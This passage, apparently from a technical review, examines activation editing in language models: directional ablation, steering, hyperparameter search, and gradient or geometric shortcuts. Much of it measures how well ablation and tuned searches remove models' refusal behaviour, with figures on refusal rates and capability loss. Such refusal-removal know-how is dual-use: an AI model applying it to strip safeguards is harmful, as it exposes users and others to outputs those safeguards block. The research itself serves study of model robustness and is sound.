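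Centering made little difference where the overlap was small, but preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more answers where it was large. Models with more overlap benefited more, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the eight models. The overlap does not explain the overall amount of rewriting, since all three edits rewrote about 60% of Qwen2.5 0.5B's answers even though that model had almost no overlap.

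In both Llama models, moving activations to the benign mean changed far more answers than plain ablation did, although the simple formula predicts less disturbance. The main problem seems to be the estimate of the mean. Dang and Ngo measured it at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit to every token of the reply, where the average was different. In Llama 3.1 8B the error was 0.21 on the cosine scale, as large as the benign average the edit was meant to correct for. If the true average during the reply was near zero, plain ablation was already close to the right value and the correction moved benign activations away from it. Re-estimating the mean on generated text made the edit much more selective in that model, though still less so than Centered Ablation.

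Editing a model's activations can change its answers without making them worse. When a judge compared edited answers with the originals, its net preference for either was at most 10 percentage points in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the move to the benign mean in Gemma 2 9B, where the judge preferred the originals by a net 23.5 points. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed by at most 0.7 points under any edit, even in the model where plain ablation rewrote 88% of answers, but a choice among four letters is much easier to preserve than the wording of a whole reply.

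Collapse was rarer but far more serious. Dang and Ngo counted a reply as collapsed if a compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its length, whereas ordinary prose shrinks to about half. On prompts that normally trigger a refusal, plain ablation made half of Gemma 2 9B's replies collapse, and centering reduced this to 1%.

They also calculated an index that divides the typical size of the subtracted scores by the typical spread of the model's own scores. Plain ablation in Gemma 2 9B had an index of 1.03. Every other combination of model and edit had an index of 0.90 or below, and on average only 0.6% of their replies collapsed. The index is better read as a warning than as a precise limit at 1. Only Gemma 2 9B crossed 1, and a fifth of its replies already collapsed in a test at three-quarters strength, where the index would have been about 0.77.

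Collapsed replies can also mislead a search, depending on which judge scores them. Two standard judges agreed on Gemma 2 9B's fluent replies, but one labelled 98.3% of the collapsed replies harmful and the other 1.7%.

This formula applies only to edits at the last layer. An edit at a middle layer passes through attention and MLPs before it reaches the output, and no comparable formula exists for it. Removing a direction with a benign component still disturbs other behaviours there, but the effect no longer corresponds to a fixed list of token scores.

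### Measured trade-offs in steering

The most detailed measurements for ordinary behaviours come from steering. Unlike ablation, steering with a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, so these results show how much editing one behaviour can disturb others, but not how much ablation would disturb them.

Raj looked for the strongest steering that stayed within a cap on capability loss, trying both to increase and to decrease seven behaviours in four models. With a cap of 1 percentage point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer. With a cap of 3 points, only one case had no usable setting. The non-zero settings selected raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions, almost exactly the gain seen during selection.

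On new questions, the effect on behaviour held more reliably than the limit on capability loss. Of the 24 non-zero settings chosen under the 1-point cap, 23 still changed the behaviour, so the low survival rate reported earlier came from capability loss.

The caps covered three multiple-choice tests. On the mathematics test GSM8K, which played no part in the selection, settings chosen under the 3-point cap lost an average of 10.2 points. With 64 problems per setting, only 14 of the 56 individual losses were statistically clear, but the average loss is hard to attribute to chance. Scores may have fallen more on GSM8K because it requires written solutions, in which one wrong step can spoil the steps after it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more for larger edits.

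Steering against sycophancy also worked in free writing, where a judge's average sycophancy score fell from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. But subtracting the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, and so did adding it. One possible explanation is that any disturbance makes a model more likely to invent things.

Herbster and colleagues show how much the form of the edit matters. They instructed models to be deceptive or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. The table compares steering with a fixed vector to the target and reflection edits described earlier, which change only activations on the wrong side of a boundary. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 82.2% on MMLU before editing.

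| Trait | Edit | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None | 24 | 94 | – |
| Honesty | Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | −13 |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | −16 |
| Honesty | Reflection | 62 | 89 | −3 |
| Compassion | None | 25 | 88 | – |
| Compassion | Fixed vector | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Compassion | Reflection | 71 | 95 | 0 |

Reflection did the least damage but also had the smallest effect on both traits, so part of its advantage comes from being a weaker edit. The target edit lost 16 points in Llama because ordinary text, such as exam questions, often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the edit changed text that didn't need correcting. A misplaced boundary does less harm with reflection, which barely moves activations that lie just beyond the boundary. In Qwen3.6 27B, the same target edit lost only about 0.6 points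 on MMLU while raising honesty from 31 to 66.

The difference between effectiveness and damage is clearer in a test on insulting language. All three edits restored most of Llama's politeness, raising its score from about 20 out of 100 to between 79 and 85. Herbster and colleagues also asked a judge to compare the steered model's answers to general instructions with the unsteered model's, where a win rate of 50% means no loss. At the strength that had restored politeness, the model steered with the fixed vector won only 6% of comparisons, while the other two edits kept the win rate between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers edited layer 26 when measuring politeness and layer 29 when measuring win rates, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

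### Capability after ablation

Young reports the broadest measurements of ablation itself. Across the 42 edited models, which included some edits that don't rely on a direction, the average change over five capability tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points. Every search capped KL divergence, so these results come from configurations selected for low damage rather than typical ones. An average over five tests can also hide a larger loss on one of them.

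In four models that normalise a layer's output, Young also tried a variant of the weight edit that corrects for the learned gains described earlier. It reduced refusal further in all four, but Gemma 4 31B lost an average of 21.4 points of capability and OLMo 2 32B lost 8.1. In OLMo 2, refusal fell by only 3.1 more points. The correction brings the edit closer to the intended algebra, but in these two models the loss of capability outweighed the further reduction in refusal. Young ran one search per model for this variant, so luck may account for some of the loss.

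Capability tests would miss two side effects that are not losses. In 41 of the 42 models, the edit also made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Macar and colleagues found an unexpected improvement in a model's ability to notice changes to its own activations.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Much of the measured damage comes from avoidable errors. Centering the direction nearly eliminated collapse in Gemma 2 9B, and changing the form of the edit preserved general answers in the test on insults. Vennemeyer and colleagues used carefully matched replies to find a praise direction that hardly affected agreement. Raj also compared the steering vectors with random ones adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The random vectors changed the target behaviour by at most 1.4 points on average in any model, compared with 8 to 17 points for the real ones. The change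 in behaviour therefore doesn't come from disturbing the model, and an edit could in principle change the behaviour without the disturbance.

But a cleaner estimate of the direction does not always make a better edit. Young cites an experiment on refusal in which matching the topics of the two prompt sets left no direction that worked. Dang and Ngo found that, of the directions they compared, the one that best distinguished the two sets of activations was the least effective to ablate. A direction can indicate a behaviour very well but have little influence on the words the model produces.

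Even with a perfect estimate, ablation disturbs other behaviour. Centering removes μ from the formula but not σ, because individual benign activations still vary along the direction, and some of that variation is useful. For example, a wedding toast should contain praise, and if the model uses the same direction for the toast as for flattering the user, removing it will make the toast worse. Plain ablation removes the direction in both cases, but an edit that acts only in certain contexts might avoid harming the toast.

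Raising the strength can't solve the problem either. In the last-layer formula, the strength w multiplies the change on the target behaviour and the change on benign text by the same factor, so the ratio between them depends only on the direction. If a behaviour has only a small component along every direction that spares benign text, no strength will remove it without also disturbing benign text.

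Emotional tone seems to be a case of this. Dang and Ngo ablated directions for happiness, sadness and fear from the last layer of three models while the models wrote stories. At w = 3, Centered Ablation removed 60% of the emotional words, but the share of stories that a judge assigned to the emotion fell by only 19 percentage points. A model can still express sadness through a story's plot, setting or pace when words like "melancholy" are suppressed. The same edits rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated requests.

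The difference was visible before the model generated any text. Along the centred directions, full ablation changed the most likely next token for 70% to 97% of the activations linked to refusal, but for only 5% to 15% of those linked to an emotion. Flattery could resemble either refusal or emotion, depending on its form. Ablating a single direction may be enough to remove a stock opening such as "What a brilliant question", which depends on a few tokens. Removing a generally admiring tone is likely to disturb other behaviours more, because the tone is spread over the whole reply.

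## Why do searches settle on poor configurations?

A search can try too few configurations to find a good one, or it can find a good one and then select another. Sometimes the search space contains no good configuration. These failures may produce similar final scores, but they need different remedies. More trials can't help if the search space leaves out the right direction, and widening the space makes a shortage of trials worse.

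### Too few trials and early concentration

A search of 100 trials can't cover a space with many parameters, so the optimiser has to generalise from a sparse sample when most of those parameters affect the score.

Optimisers save trials by concentrating on regions that have done well so far, but this can lead them to neglect a better region. In the earlier TPE example, eight trials made layer 13 look best for reducing flattery. Suppose layer 26 is actually best, with a loss of 0.10, but only layers 25 to 27 work well. The search has tried layers 24 and 28 and found losses of 0.85 and 0.95. TPE therefore gives layer 26 a ratio of only 0.26, compared with 8.5 for layer 13. It also draws most of its candidates from near the good trials, so only about 1% of them would be at layer 26. The search will eventually return to the upper layers, but it may run out of trials first.

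Watanabe notes that TPE is certain to find the best configuration eventually if it sometimes picks a candidate at random instead of the one with the highest ratio. That guarantee is of little use in a search of 100 or 200 trials, so he studies the ordinary version.

Too much exploration also wastes trials. Abe and colleagues tested one version of TPE that accounted for the distances between options but smoothed over them too heavily. On a problem with 1,000 options, it spread its trials so widely that it did worse than random search.

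### Flat scores

An optimiser needs differences in score to tell which configurations are better. A count of flattering replies can miss partial progress, because a reply still counts as flattering until the edit is strong enough to change its wording.

The earlier last-layer example, in which "Brilliant" starts with the highest score, shows how this happens. If the model always writes the most likely word, small edits have these effects:

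| Amount | Probability of "Brilliant" | Word written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Brilliant |
| 0.2 | 56% | Brilliant |
| 0.4 | 46% | Brilliant |
| 0.6 | 35% | The |

As the strength increases, the probability falls steadily, but the count stays the same until somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Meanwhile the KL divergence rises, so a search that combines it with the count is pushed back towards a strength of 0. With many varied prompts, the replies change at different strengths and the count falls more gradually, so a flat count is most likely when the prompts are few or very similar.

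Scoring configurations by the probability of a flattering opening would give the optimiser a graded score to improve. A judge would still need to check for flattery later in the reply before the final choice is made.

### When one strength depends on another

Suppose either of two layers can produce flattery on its own. If we ablate them with strengths w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1, the share of flattery left is max(1 − w₁, 1 − w₂), and the damage to other outputs is 0.05(w₁² + w₂²). The loss is the sum of the two.

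| w₁ | w₂ | Flattery left | Damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

From (0, 0), changing either strength alone only adds damage, so a search that tunes one strength at a time will leave both at 0, even though (1, 1) removes all the flattery with damage of 0.10. The same search would also get stuck if it started at (0.5, 0.5), because raising one strength adds damage and removes no flattery, while lowering one brings flattery back faster than it reduces the damage. Shortlisting layers by their individual effects would also fail, because both layers would look useless.

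Changing both strengths together solves the problem. Both are at least 0.8 in 4% of the search space, so 100 random trials have a 98% chance of including such a configuration. With five redundant layers instead of two, the good region shrinks to 0.03% of the space and the chance falls to 3%. TPE can do better than random search, even if it models each strength separately. The best trials so far will tend to have high values for every strength, so each density will give more weight to high values. Since later layers sometimes compensate for an edit to earlier ones, similar redundancy could well occur in a real model.

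Modelling the two strengths separately fails when the right value of one depends on the other. Suppose only the strength pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) work: at (0, 0) the flattery remains, and at (1, 1) the text becomes incoherent. If the good trials are split evenly between these two pairs, a model that treats the strengths separately proposes all four combinations equally often and wastes half its samples on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

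The bad trials can't correct this. If they are evenly divided between (0, 0) and (1, 1), each strength is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, just as in the good trials, so the ratio of good to bad density is the same for all four combinations, however many trials there are. Each additional independent pair halves the share of samples that are right in every pair. With 14 strengths in seven such pairs, that share is only 1 in 128.

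An even split is the worst case, though. If three quarters of the good trials are at (1, 0), 62.5% of the samples are at one of the two solutions, and that share can keep growing as the search adds more successes at (1, 0). Early concentration helps in this example because either solution will do.

Watanabe shows a milder form of the problem on a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is in the middle. When the optimiser modelled each parameter separately, its trials gathered along two lines that cross at the lowest point. On each line one parameter is right, but the other can be far off. When it modelled the parameters jointly, it covered the middle and then explored elsewhere.

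### Noise and the luckiest trial

A score from a small set of prompts is partly luck. If a configuration leaves flattery in 20% of replies, its measured rate on 100 random prompts has a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Now suppose a search tries 20 configurations that are all equally good. The lowest of 20 independent measurements is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. The winner will therefore look like about 12.5%, and then leave flattery in 20% of replies to new prompts.

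Because the 20 configurations are equally good, luck has so far only made the winner look better than it is. Luck can also lead to a worse choice when one configuration really is better. If we add a configuration with a true rate of 15%, it will win only about 30% of the time, because one of the other 20 usually gets a better score by chance. More trials make a very lucky score more likely, so with 100 equally good configurations, the winner would appear to have a rate of about 10.5%. Noise can also misdirect the search before the final choice, because TPE puts a lucky trial in its good group and tries more configurations near it.

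Searches usually score every trial on the same prompts, which reduces this problem. If the prompts happen to elicit little flattery, every configuration looks better and the ranking may not change. The calculation above treats the errors as independent, so when similar configurations succeed and fail on the same prompts, it overstates the risk of choosing the wrong one. But even with shared prompts, the winning score isn't a fair estimate of how that configuration will perform on new prompts.

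### Choosing the wrong trial

Young rescored the selected models on the development prompts, covering the main set of 42 and four other variants. The keyword count of refusals rose in 27 models, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 9. A small rise is expected after selecting the lowest of many measurements. The median change was 1 refusal in 100, so chance differences between two measurements on the same prompts were mostly small.

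Because the rule has a sharp limit, a small difference in KL can still make it pass over a much more effective configuration. Four of the 46 models came out slightly above the KL cap the second time. If the search had recorded those values, the rule would have rejected their configurations. In one case, a difference of less than 0.005 in KL would have led it to choose a configuration with 87 keyword refusals in 100 instead of one with 74.

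Results on new prompts were less consistent. Young compared the kinds of edit within 12 sets of searches, each covering one model and one seed. The edit that did best on the development set also did best on the held-out set in only 7 of them. Choosing at random among the four or five edits in each set would have picked the best one about 3 times, so the development scores were useful but unreliable. Noise is only part of the explanation, because the held-out test also used different sources of prompts and a judge instead of keywords.

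The two sets of scores could support opposite conclusions about which model refused less after editing. For every edit, the newer of the two smaller models had fewer keyword refusals than the older one on the development set, but more judged refusals on the held-out set.

The finished model can also behave differently from the selected trial. One kind of edit requires rerunning a fitting procedure to build the final model. In the four cases where Young did this on a different type of graphics processor from the one used in the search, the number of refusals changed by 5 to 9 in 100. In the four larger models rebuilt on the same type, it changed by at most 2 in 100.

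### When the direction is wrong

A search space can exclude the right direction as well as the right combination of layers. *Topological Steering* argues that a difference in means can blend several forms of one behaviour into a direction that suits none of them.

Suppose half of a model's flattering replies praise the question and the other half praise the user's character. Compared with neutral replies, praise for the question adds (2, 0) to the activation and praise for the user adds (0, 2). The difference in means is (1, 1), so the unit direction is r = (0.71, 0.71). Ablation then has these effects:

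| Strength w | Praise for the question | Praise for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |

At w = 1, half of each kind of praise remains, and the edit pushes the other coordinate below its neutral value. At w = 2, the praise is gone, but that side effect doubles. No strength brings both kinds of reply back to neutral. Ablating the two original directions separately would, but a search that varies only the layer and strength of the average direction can't find that edit.

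*Topological Steering* builds its direction from clusters of related activations. The averaging argument motivates the method, but the paper does not claim that the method outperforms highly optimised alternatives. It is therefore unclear how often averaging ruins a direction in practice.

### How reliable were Young's searches?

Young repeated ten of the searches with a new seed, covering five kinds of edit on the two smaller models. The edited model's refusal rate on held-out requests changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. In three of the repeats, memory limits also forced a change in batch size. The standard deviation between repeats was 9.2 points with those three cases and 7.2 without them.

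Variation this large can create or hide a difference between two models. One kind of edit left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer small model than in the older one with one seed, but the difference was zero with the other. If the same variation applies to the larger models, the difference between two single searches has a standard deviation of about 13 points. Of Young's 16 comparisons between an older and a newer large model, 11 were within two standard deviations of zero. The ranking of the edits was more stable. The kind of edit accounted for 94% of the variance in results in one small model and 88% in the other.

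The change in held-out results shows that a single search is unreliable, but either chance in the selection or a search that missed the best region could have caused it. The development scores are more informative. In the most extreme case, one seed ended with 55 keyword refusals in 100 and the other with 20, although both searches used the same prompts, search space, KL cap and number of trials. The first search therefore missed a configuration that was much better by its own scoring. Neither a restricted search space nor the selection rule can explain that gap, which is far larger than the usual change when Young scored a model twice. Separate modelling of the parameters can't explain it either, because Young used the joint version of TPE. The remaining explanations are too few trials, early concentration, or both.

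Some searches had too few trials. Each of the 42 main searches had 100, and 8 of them still improved after trial 75, by 1 to 14 refusals in 100. The other 34 had reached their final refusal count by then, but they might also have improved with more trials, since a search can go 25 trials without progress and still improve later.

The timing also raises doubts about how much the optimiser helped. The first 30 trials of each search were random, and 10 of the 42 searches reached their final count during those trials. If all 100 trials had been random, the best one would have fallen in the first 30 about 30% of the time, or in 12 or 13 searches. It would have fallen in the last 25 in 10 or 11 searches, compared with the 8 that improved late, so the pattern looks much like random search. This is only suggestive, because Young ran no random searches for comparison. Searches on the larger models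 also shared a seed, so those with the same parameters had identical random starts. In two cases, searches on two different models selected exactly the same configuration.

One reason for the weak guidance may be that TPE optimised the whole Pareto front, while the selection rule used only the best configuration under the cap. Four searches never tried a configuration above the cap. In another, 90 of the 100 trials exceeded it, leaving only 10 eligible. A plot of the results can be misleading when trials are spread this unevenly. In one search on Gemma 4 31B, the curve showed little further improvement at higher KL, which Young attributes to having only 14 trials above the cap rather than to a limit on what the edit could do.

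Some winners were also close to the edge of the search range. In 14 of 24 searches for direction-based edits on the larger models, the winner had at least one strength parameter at the strong end of its range. That is a good reason to test a wider range, but it doesn't establish that the range was the problem. Young looked more closely at eight searches with almost no trials above the cap. In seven of them, the trials with the highest peak strength did no better than the winner.

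### Edits that did better, and one that failed

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than the best model from Young's own searches on the same original model, two were not significantly different, and two refused more. The four that refused less also changed other outputs more, with a teacher-forced divergence of 0.085 to 0.151 nats per token, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for the best of Young's models. Their average capability scores were still within 1 percentage point of the originals.

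The four models show that editing could achieve more than Young's searches found, but not that the searches missed a better configuration within the cap. The models' makers may have accepted more divergence, used a different search space, or run more trials. In that case, Young's optimiser could have worked well and still produced a weaker edit.

One published model is harder to explain this way. Its makers used the same kind of edit and the same default settings as Young, but with 60 trials instead of 100. They reported no keyword refusals on 100 prompts, at a KL well under Young's cap, while Young's two searches for that edit ended with 59 and 63 keyword refusals. On the held-out set, the published model refused 26.4% of requests and Young's refused 40.4%. This suggests an unlucky search, but Young didn't test the published configuration directly, so a difference in hardware or software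 could also be the cause.

One search, on Gemma 4 31B, found no useful trade-off. Removing a difference-in-means direction left at least 98 keyword refusals in 100 in every trial with a KL below 3, which is thirty times the cap. The count fell only in trials where the edit had changed the model drastically. The score was flat across the entire usable region, so it gave the optimiser no indication of which configurations there were better. On the held-out set, the selected model refused slightly more than the original.

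The cause of the failure in Gemma 4 31B is unknown. A few coordinates with very large values might have dominated the estimated direction, as other researchers have suggested for similar failures in Gemma 3. Young checked the learned gains that could amplify such coordinates and found large ones in Gemma 4 31B, but also in the older Gemma 2 27B, where the same kind of edit did have an effect. The gains alone don't explain the failure, and Young did not measure the activations. Judging by the scores, a poor direction seems more likely than too few trials, since 28 trials with very different parameters all gave nearly the same count.

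### Remedies and their costs

Running several searches with different seeds is the most direct protection against an unlucky search. If half of all searches end in the wrong region, three independent searches will all do so only one time in eight. A single search three times as long might spend the extra trials in the region where it had already settled. Watanabe also prefers several independent runs of TPE when the budget is large.

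Each additional seed helps less than the one before. If results vary with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, as in Young's repeats, the best of two searches will on average be about 5 points better than a typical one, the best of three about 8 points better, and the best of five about 11. These figures assume that the results follow a bell curve and that the best one can be identified accurately. A second seed also roughly doubles the search time and adds models to test. In Young's study, testing took about as many hours of computing as all the searches.

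Splitting a fixed number of trials across several searches also leaves fewer guided trials, because every search needs its own random start. If each search starts with 30 random trials, three searches of 100 trials have 210 guided trials in total, whereas one search of 300 has 270. Very short searches may have too few guided trials to help.

Retesting the best-scoring configurations on new prompts reduces the effect of noise. In the earlier example, one configuration has a true flattery rate of 15% and 20 others have a rate of 20%. The better configuration gets the lowest score only about 30% of the time, but it is among the best five about 70% of the time. When it is among those five, testing each of them on 400 new prompts would identify it about 90% of the time. This raises the overall chance of choosing it from about 30% to a little over 60%.

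The second test takes 2,000 replies, almost as many as the original 21 trials on 100 prompts each. In a search of 100 trials, it would add only a fifth to the number of replies. Because the new prompts are used to select a configuration, the winner's score on them is slightly too good. If all five configurations had a true score of 20%, the winner would look about 2 points better than it is. An unbiased final score requires a third set of prompts that was not used in either choice.

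Running more trials is worthwhile if the score is still improving late in the search. Each trial adds compute and another chance for a configuration to score well by luck, so a longer search needs a more careful final test. Using more prompts per trial reduces noise throughout the search, but halving the standard error takes four times as many replies. Searching with a small set of prompts and retesting a shortlist of configurations usually takes less compute.

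When the best configuration found has a parameter at the edge of its range, a wider range for that parameter is worth trying. Doubling one range only doubles the search space. Widening every range at once is rarely a good idea, because doubling the range of each of 14 strengths makes the space 16,384 times larger, and much of the added space may contain only broken models. Adding a new direction or a separate strength for some layers can solve problems that a wider range can't, but it also gives the optimiser more to tune.

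A second optimiser, such as a Gaussian process, can reveal a weakness in the first. Random search is also a useful check because it doesn't concentrate its trials. If it does as well as TPE with the same number of trials, TPE's added complexity is not helping. Either check takes about as much compute as running another seed. But a second optimiser that uses the same search space, prompts and selection rule is affected by any faults in them, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the result is good.

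### Why a failed search does not show that a behaviour is robust

A failed search shows only that none of the configurations it tried worked. Even for random search, this is weak evidence that no good configuration exists. If 3% of a search space is good, 100 random trials will miss all of it about 5% of the time, so 100 failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 3% of the space being good. In the earlier example with 14 blocks and five possible strengths for each, 3% would be about 180 million configurations.

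TPE has no such simple limit, because each trial depends on the ones before it. A TPE search that concentrates early on one region can produce 70 nearly identical failures. Failures in one search space, however many, also provide no evidence about directions or kinds of edit outside it.

The number of refusals left after a search is an upper limit on how many must remain, since a better edit may leave fewer. For example, the search on Gemma 4 31B failed, but Young removed nearly all of the same model's refusals with a different kind of edit, which adjusts each weight matrix without first estimating a direction. Someone who had run only the failed search might have concluded that the model was highly resistant.

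Young recommends supporting a claim of resistance by testing at least two different kinds of edit, with two or more seeds for each and several limits on divergence. The held-out prompts should come from more than one source. At least two judges should score the replies, and people should check a sample of the disagreements. If every search still fails, the claim becomes more credible, but only for those edits and budgets. These searches don't test retraining, which is another way to change the model's behaviour.

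## Can geometry or gradients replace the search?

A black-box trial requires dozens of generated replies but returns only one or two scores. Access to the model's internals provides more information. The activations recorded to estimate a direction show how the two sets of replies differ at every layer, and gradients give the slope of a smooth score with respect to every parameter of the edit at once. Several methods use this information to set part of the configuration, which leaves less to find by trial and error.

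### Ranking layers by separation

*Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well replies with and without a behaviour separate along the direction:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average components along the direction with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are the corresponding standard deviations. So d′ is the gap between the two averages in units of the groups' typical spread.

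Suppose that at layer 15 the flattering replies average 3, the neutral ones average 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ is 2.5. At layer 28 the averages are 8 and 2, but the standard deviations are 4, so d′ is 1.5. The gap between the averages is wider at layer 28, but the groups overlap more, so layer 15 ranks higher. The calculation reuses the activations that produced the direction, so it needs no further runs of the model.

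*Sweep Less, Steer More* tested this ranking by adding vectors for five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs per behaviour. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and testing the top three took 15. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that each smaller search achieved.

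| Test, and where the activations came from | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Written replies, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Written replies, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Written replies, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were poor, which the medians don't show. With directions from the last token of the reply, the top three layers raised Qwen's sycophancy score from 0.39 to 0.52, while the best layer raised it to 0.84. In Llama, the top three layers raised hallucination on multiple-choice questions from 36% to 66%, compared with 80% at the best layer. Each test set had only 50 questions or 32 prompts, but these gaps are too large to be explained by a few unlucky replies.

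### Would the ranking work for ablation?

All these runs added a vector to strengthen a behaviour. Adding a vector can induce a behaviour at a layer where the model wasn't representing it, whereas ablation can only remove what is already there. The ranking would apply to ablation only if later layers used the component at the top-ranked layer and couldn't rebuild it once it was removed. Good separation doesn't guarantee either condition. Among the directions Dang and Ngo compared, the one that best separated the activations was the least effective to ablate.

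Damage is a further problem, because d′ depends on the gap between the groups and ignores how far both lie from 0. Consider two layers with the same d′ and a standard deviation of 1 in each group:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral average | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Flattering average | 3 | 13 |
| d′ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean squared change to flattering replies at w = 1 | 10 | 170 |
| Mean squared change to neutral replies at w = 1 | 1.25 | 111.25 |

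At layer A, full ablation moves flattering activations eight times as much as neutral ones in squared distance. At layer B the ratio is only 1.5, although the two layers rank equally. If the edit moves the component to the neutral average instead of to 0, the ratio is 1 + d′², or 7.25, at both layers. So d′ is better suited to that kind of edit, or to one like Centered Ablation that first removes the common component from the direction, than to plain ablation.

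If the edit removes one direction at every layer, d′ can at most help choose which layer to take that direction from. The direction would still have to work at all the other layers.

### Choosing settings for robot control

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, took the geometric approach further, in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They recorded activations during successful and failed attempts at a task. From these they built a matrix C that keeps the directions prominent in successes but not in failures, and shrinks the rest. The edit is

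h' = (1 − β)h + βCh

where β is the strength. If C removed a single direction r and kept everything else, this would be directional ablation with w = β. The edit is therefore a closer relative of ablation than adding a vector is.

Besides the strength, the method needs a layer and an "aperture", which sets how much a direction must vary before C keeps it. Miao and colleagues chose the layer where C kept the most on average. In one model with four candidate layers, C's average scaling factor was 0.016, 0.059, 0.092 and 0.082 from the earliest to the latest, so they chose the third. They picked apertures at which the matrices for success and failure overlapped by 85% to 95%. With more overlap, the matrices differ too little to steer the robot effectively, and with less, the edit destabilises it. Only the strength required new attempts at the task, and they tried just two values.

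This procedure tested 3% to 8% of the full grid and reached 92% to 93% of the best success rate. The second figure makes the procedure look better than it is, because the robots often succeeded without steering. One model, GR00T, succeeded in 59% of attempts without steering and 75% with the best version of the method, so leaving it unsteered would have scored 79% on the same measure. A score of 93% therefore amounts to about two thirds of the possible improvement. In a model where steering helped more, raising success from 43% to 80%, the procedure kept about 83% of the improvement. *Sweep Less, Steer More* measured improvement directly, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.

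The procedure chose the best layer for only 5 of 10 tasks in one benchmark, though the wrong layer was usually less than 5 percentage points worse. Miao and colleagues had also dropped a third, higher strength after preliminary experiments on the same benchmarks, which gives the procedure a small advantage. They leave open whether it works for other architectures. A bigger limitation for ablation is that the success rate measures only the steered task, while a rule for ablation would also have to limit damage to everything else.

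### Learning the replacement value

Gradients can set numbers that geometry only approximates. An early example is optimal ablation, the 2024 method that Li and Janson used to find the least harmful constant. It replaces a component of the model with the value

a* = the a that minimises the average loss between the edited and original outputs

If the component is a direction r, a* is the value m in the formula h' = h − (h·r − m)r. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, repeatedly measuring which way the loss falls on a small batch of prompts and taking a small step that way.

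They also prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*, whether it is 0, the mean, or a value taken from a random other prompt. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. Gradient descent may still fail to find a*.

The best constant can differ from the mean because some prompts are more sensitive than others. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate formula in which each input counts in proportion to its curvature, that is, how sharply the loss rises as the value moves away from the original. Suppose three neutral replies have components of 0, 1 and 5, and the last is eight times as sensitive as the others. The mean is 2, but the weighted average is (0 + 1 + 8 × 5)/10 = 4.1, which cuts the approximate loss by more than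 half. (The full formula also has a term for the average slope, taken here as 0.)

As with the KL divergence, the loss for an edit against flattery should be measured only on prompts that the original model answers without flattery. Optimal ablation finds the least damaging m for a given layer and direction, but it can't choose either.

Later evidence on learned constants is mixed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the small part of a model that performs a task. In GPT-2, learned constants gave an error of 0.30, about the same as means (0.29), while values from a carefully matched second prompt gave 0.03. The test also used matched prompts, which favoured the matched-prompt values, and the researchers learned the constants separately from the rest of the search to save compute. They found exact optimal ablation too slow for the larger models.

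### Learning the direction

Gradient descent can also learn the direction. In general terms, the method minimises

L(r) = (loss on the behaviour) + λ × (KL divergence on benign prompts)

with the direction r ablated in both terms. The first term is low when the edited model no longer shows the behaviour. The second is the penalty for changing other outputs. Each step changes all the coordinates of r slightly, then rescales r to length 1. In a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, one gradient gives 5,376 slopes for a few times the compute of an ordinary run, so directions that are out of reach for trial and error become searchable.

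The first term is difficult for gradient descent because a tiny change to an edit usually doesn't change the judge's score. Gradient descent therefore needs a smooth substitute, usually the probability that the edited model gives to a fixed target text. For flattery, the target could be a plain answer that the model wrote when told not to praise anyone.

In the earlier last-layer example, the unedited model gives "The" a probability of 24.5%. If the target text begins with "The", the loss on that word is −ln(0.245), or about 1.41. Raising the ablation strength from 0 to 0.2 lowers this loss to 1.17, although the model still writes "Brilliant".

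The probability of a target text is an imperfect substitute for the judge's score. An edit can make a plain opening very likely but leave flattery in the second paragraph, and an equally plain answer counts as a failure if its wording differs from the target. Reinforcement learning can estimate a gradient from the judge's own scores, but it needs many sampled replies and so requires most of the computation that the search trials would. In practice, the learned direction still has to pass a judge's check at the end.

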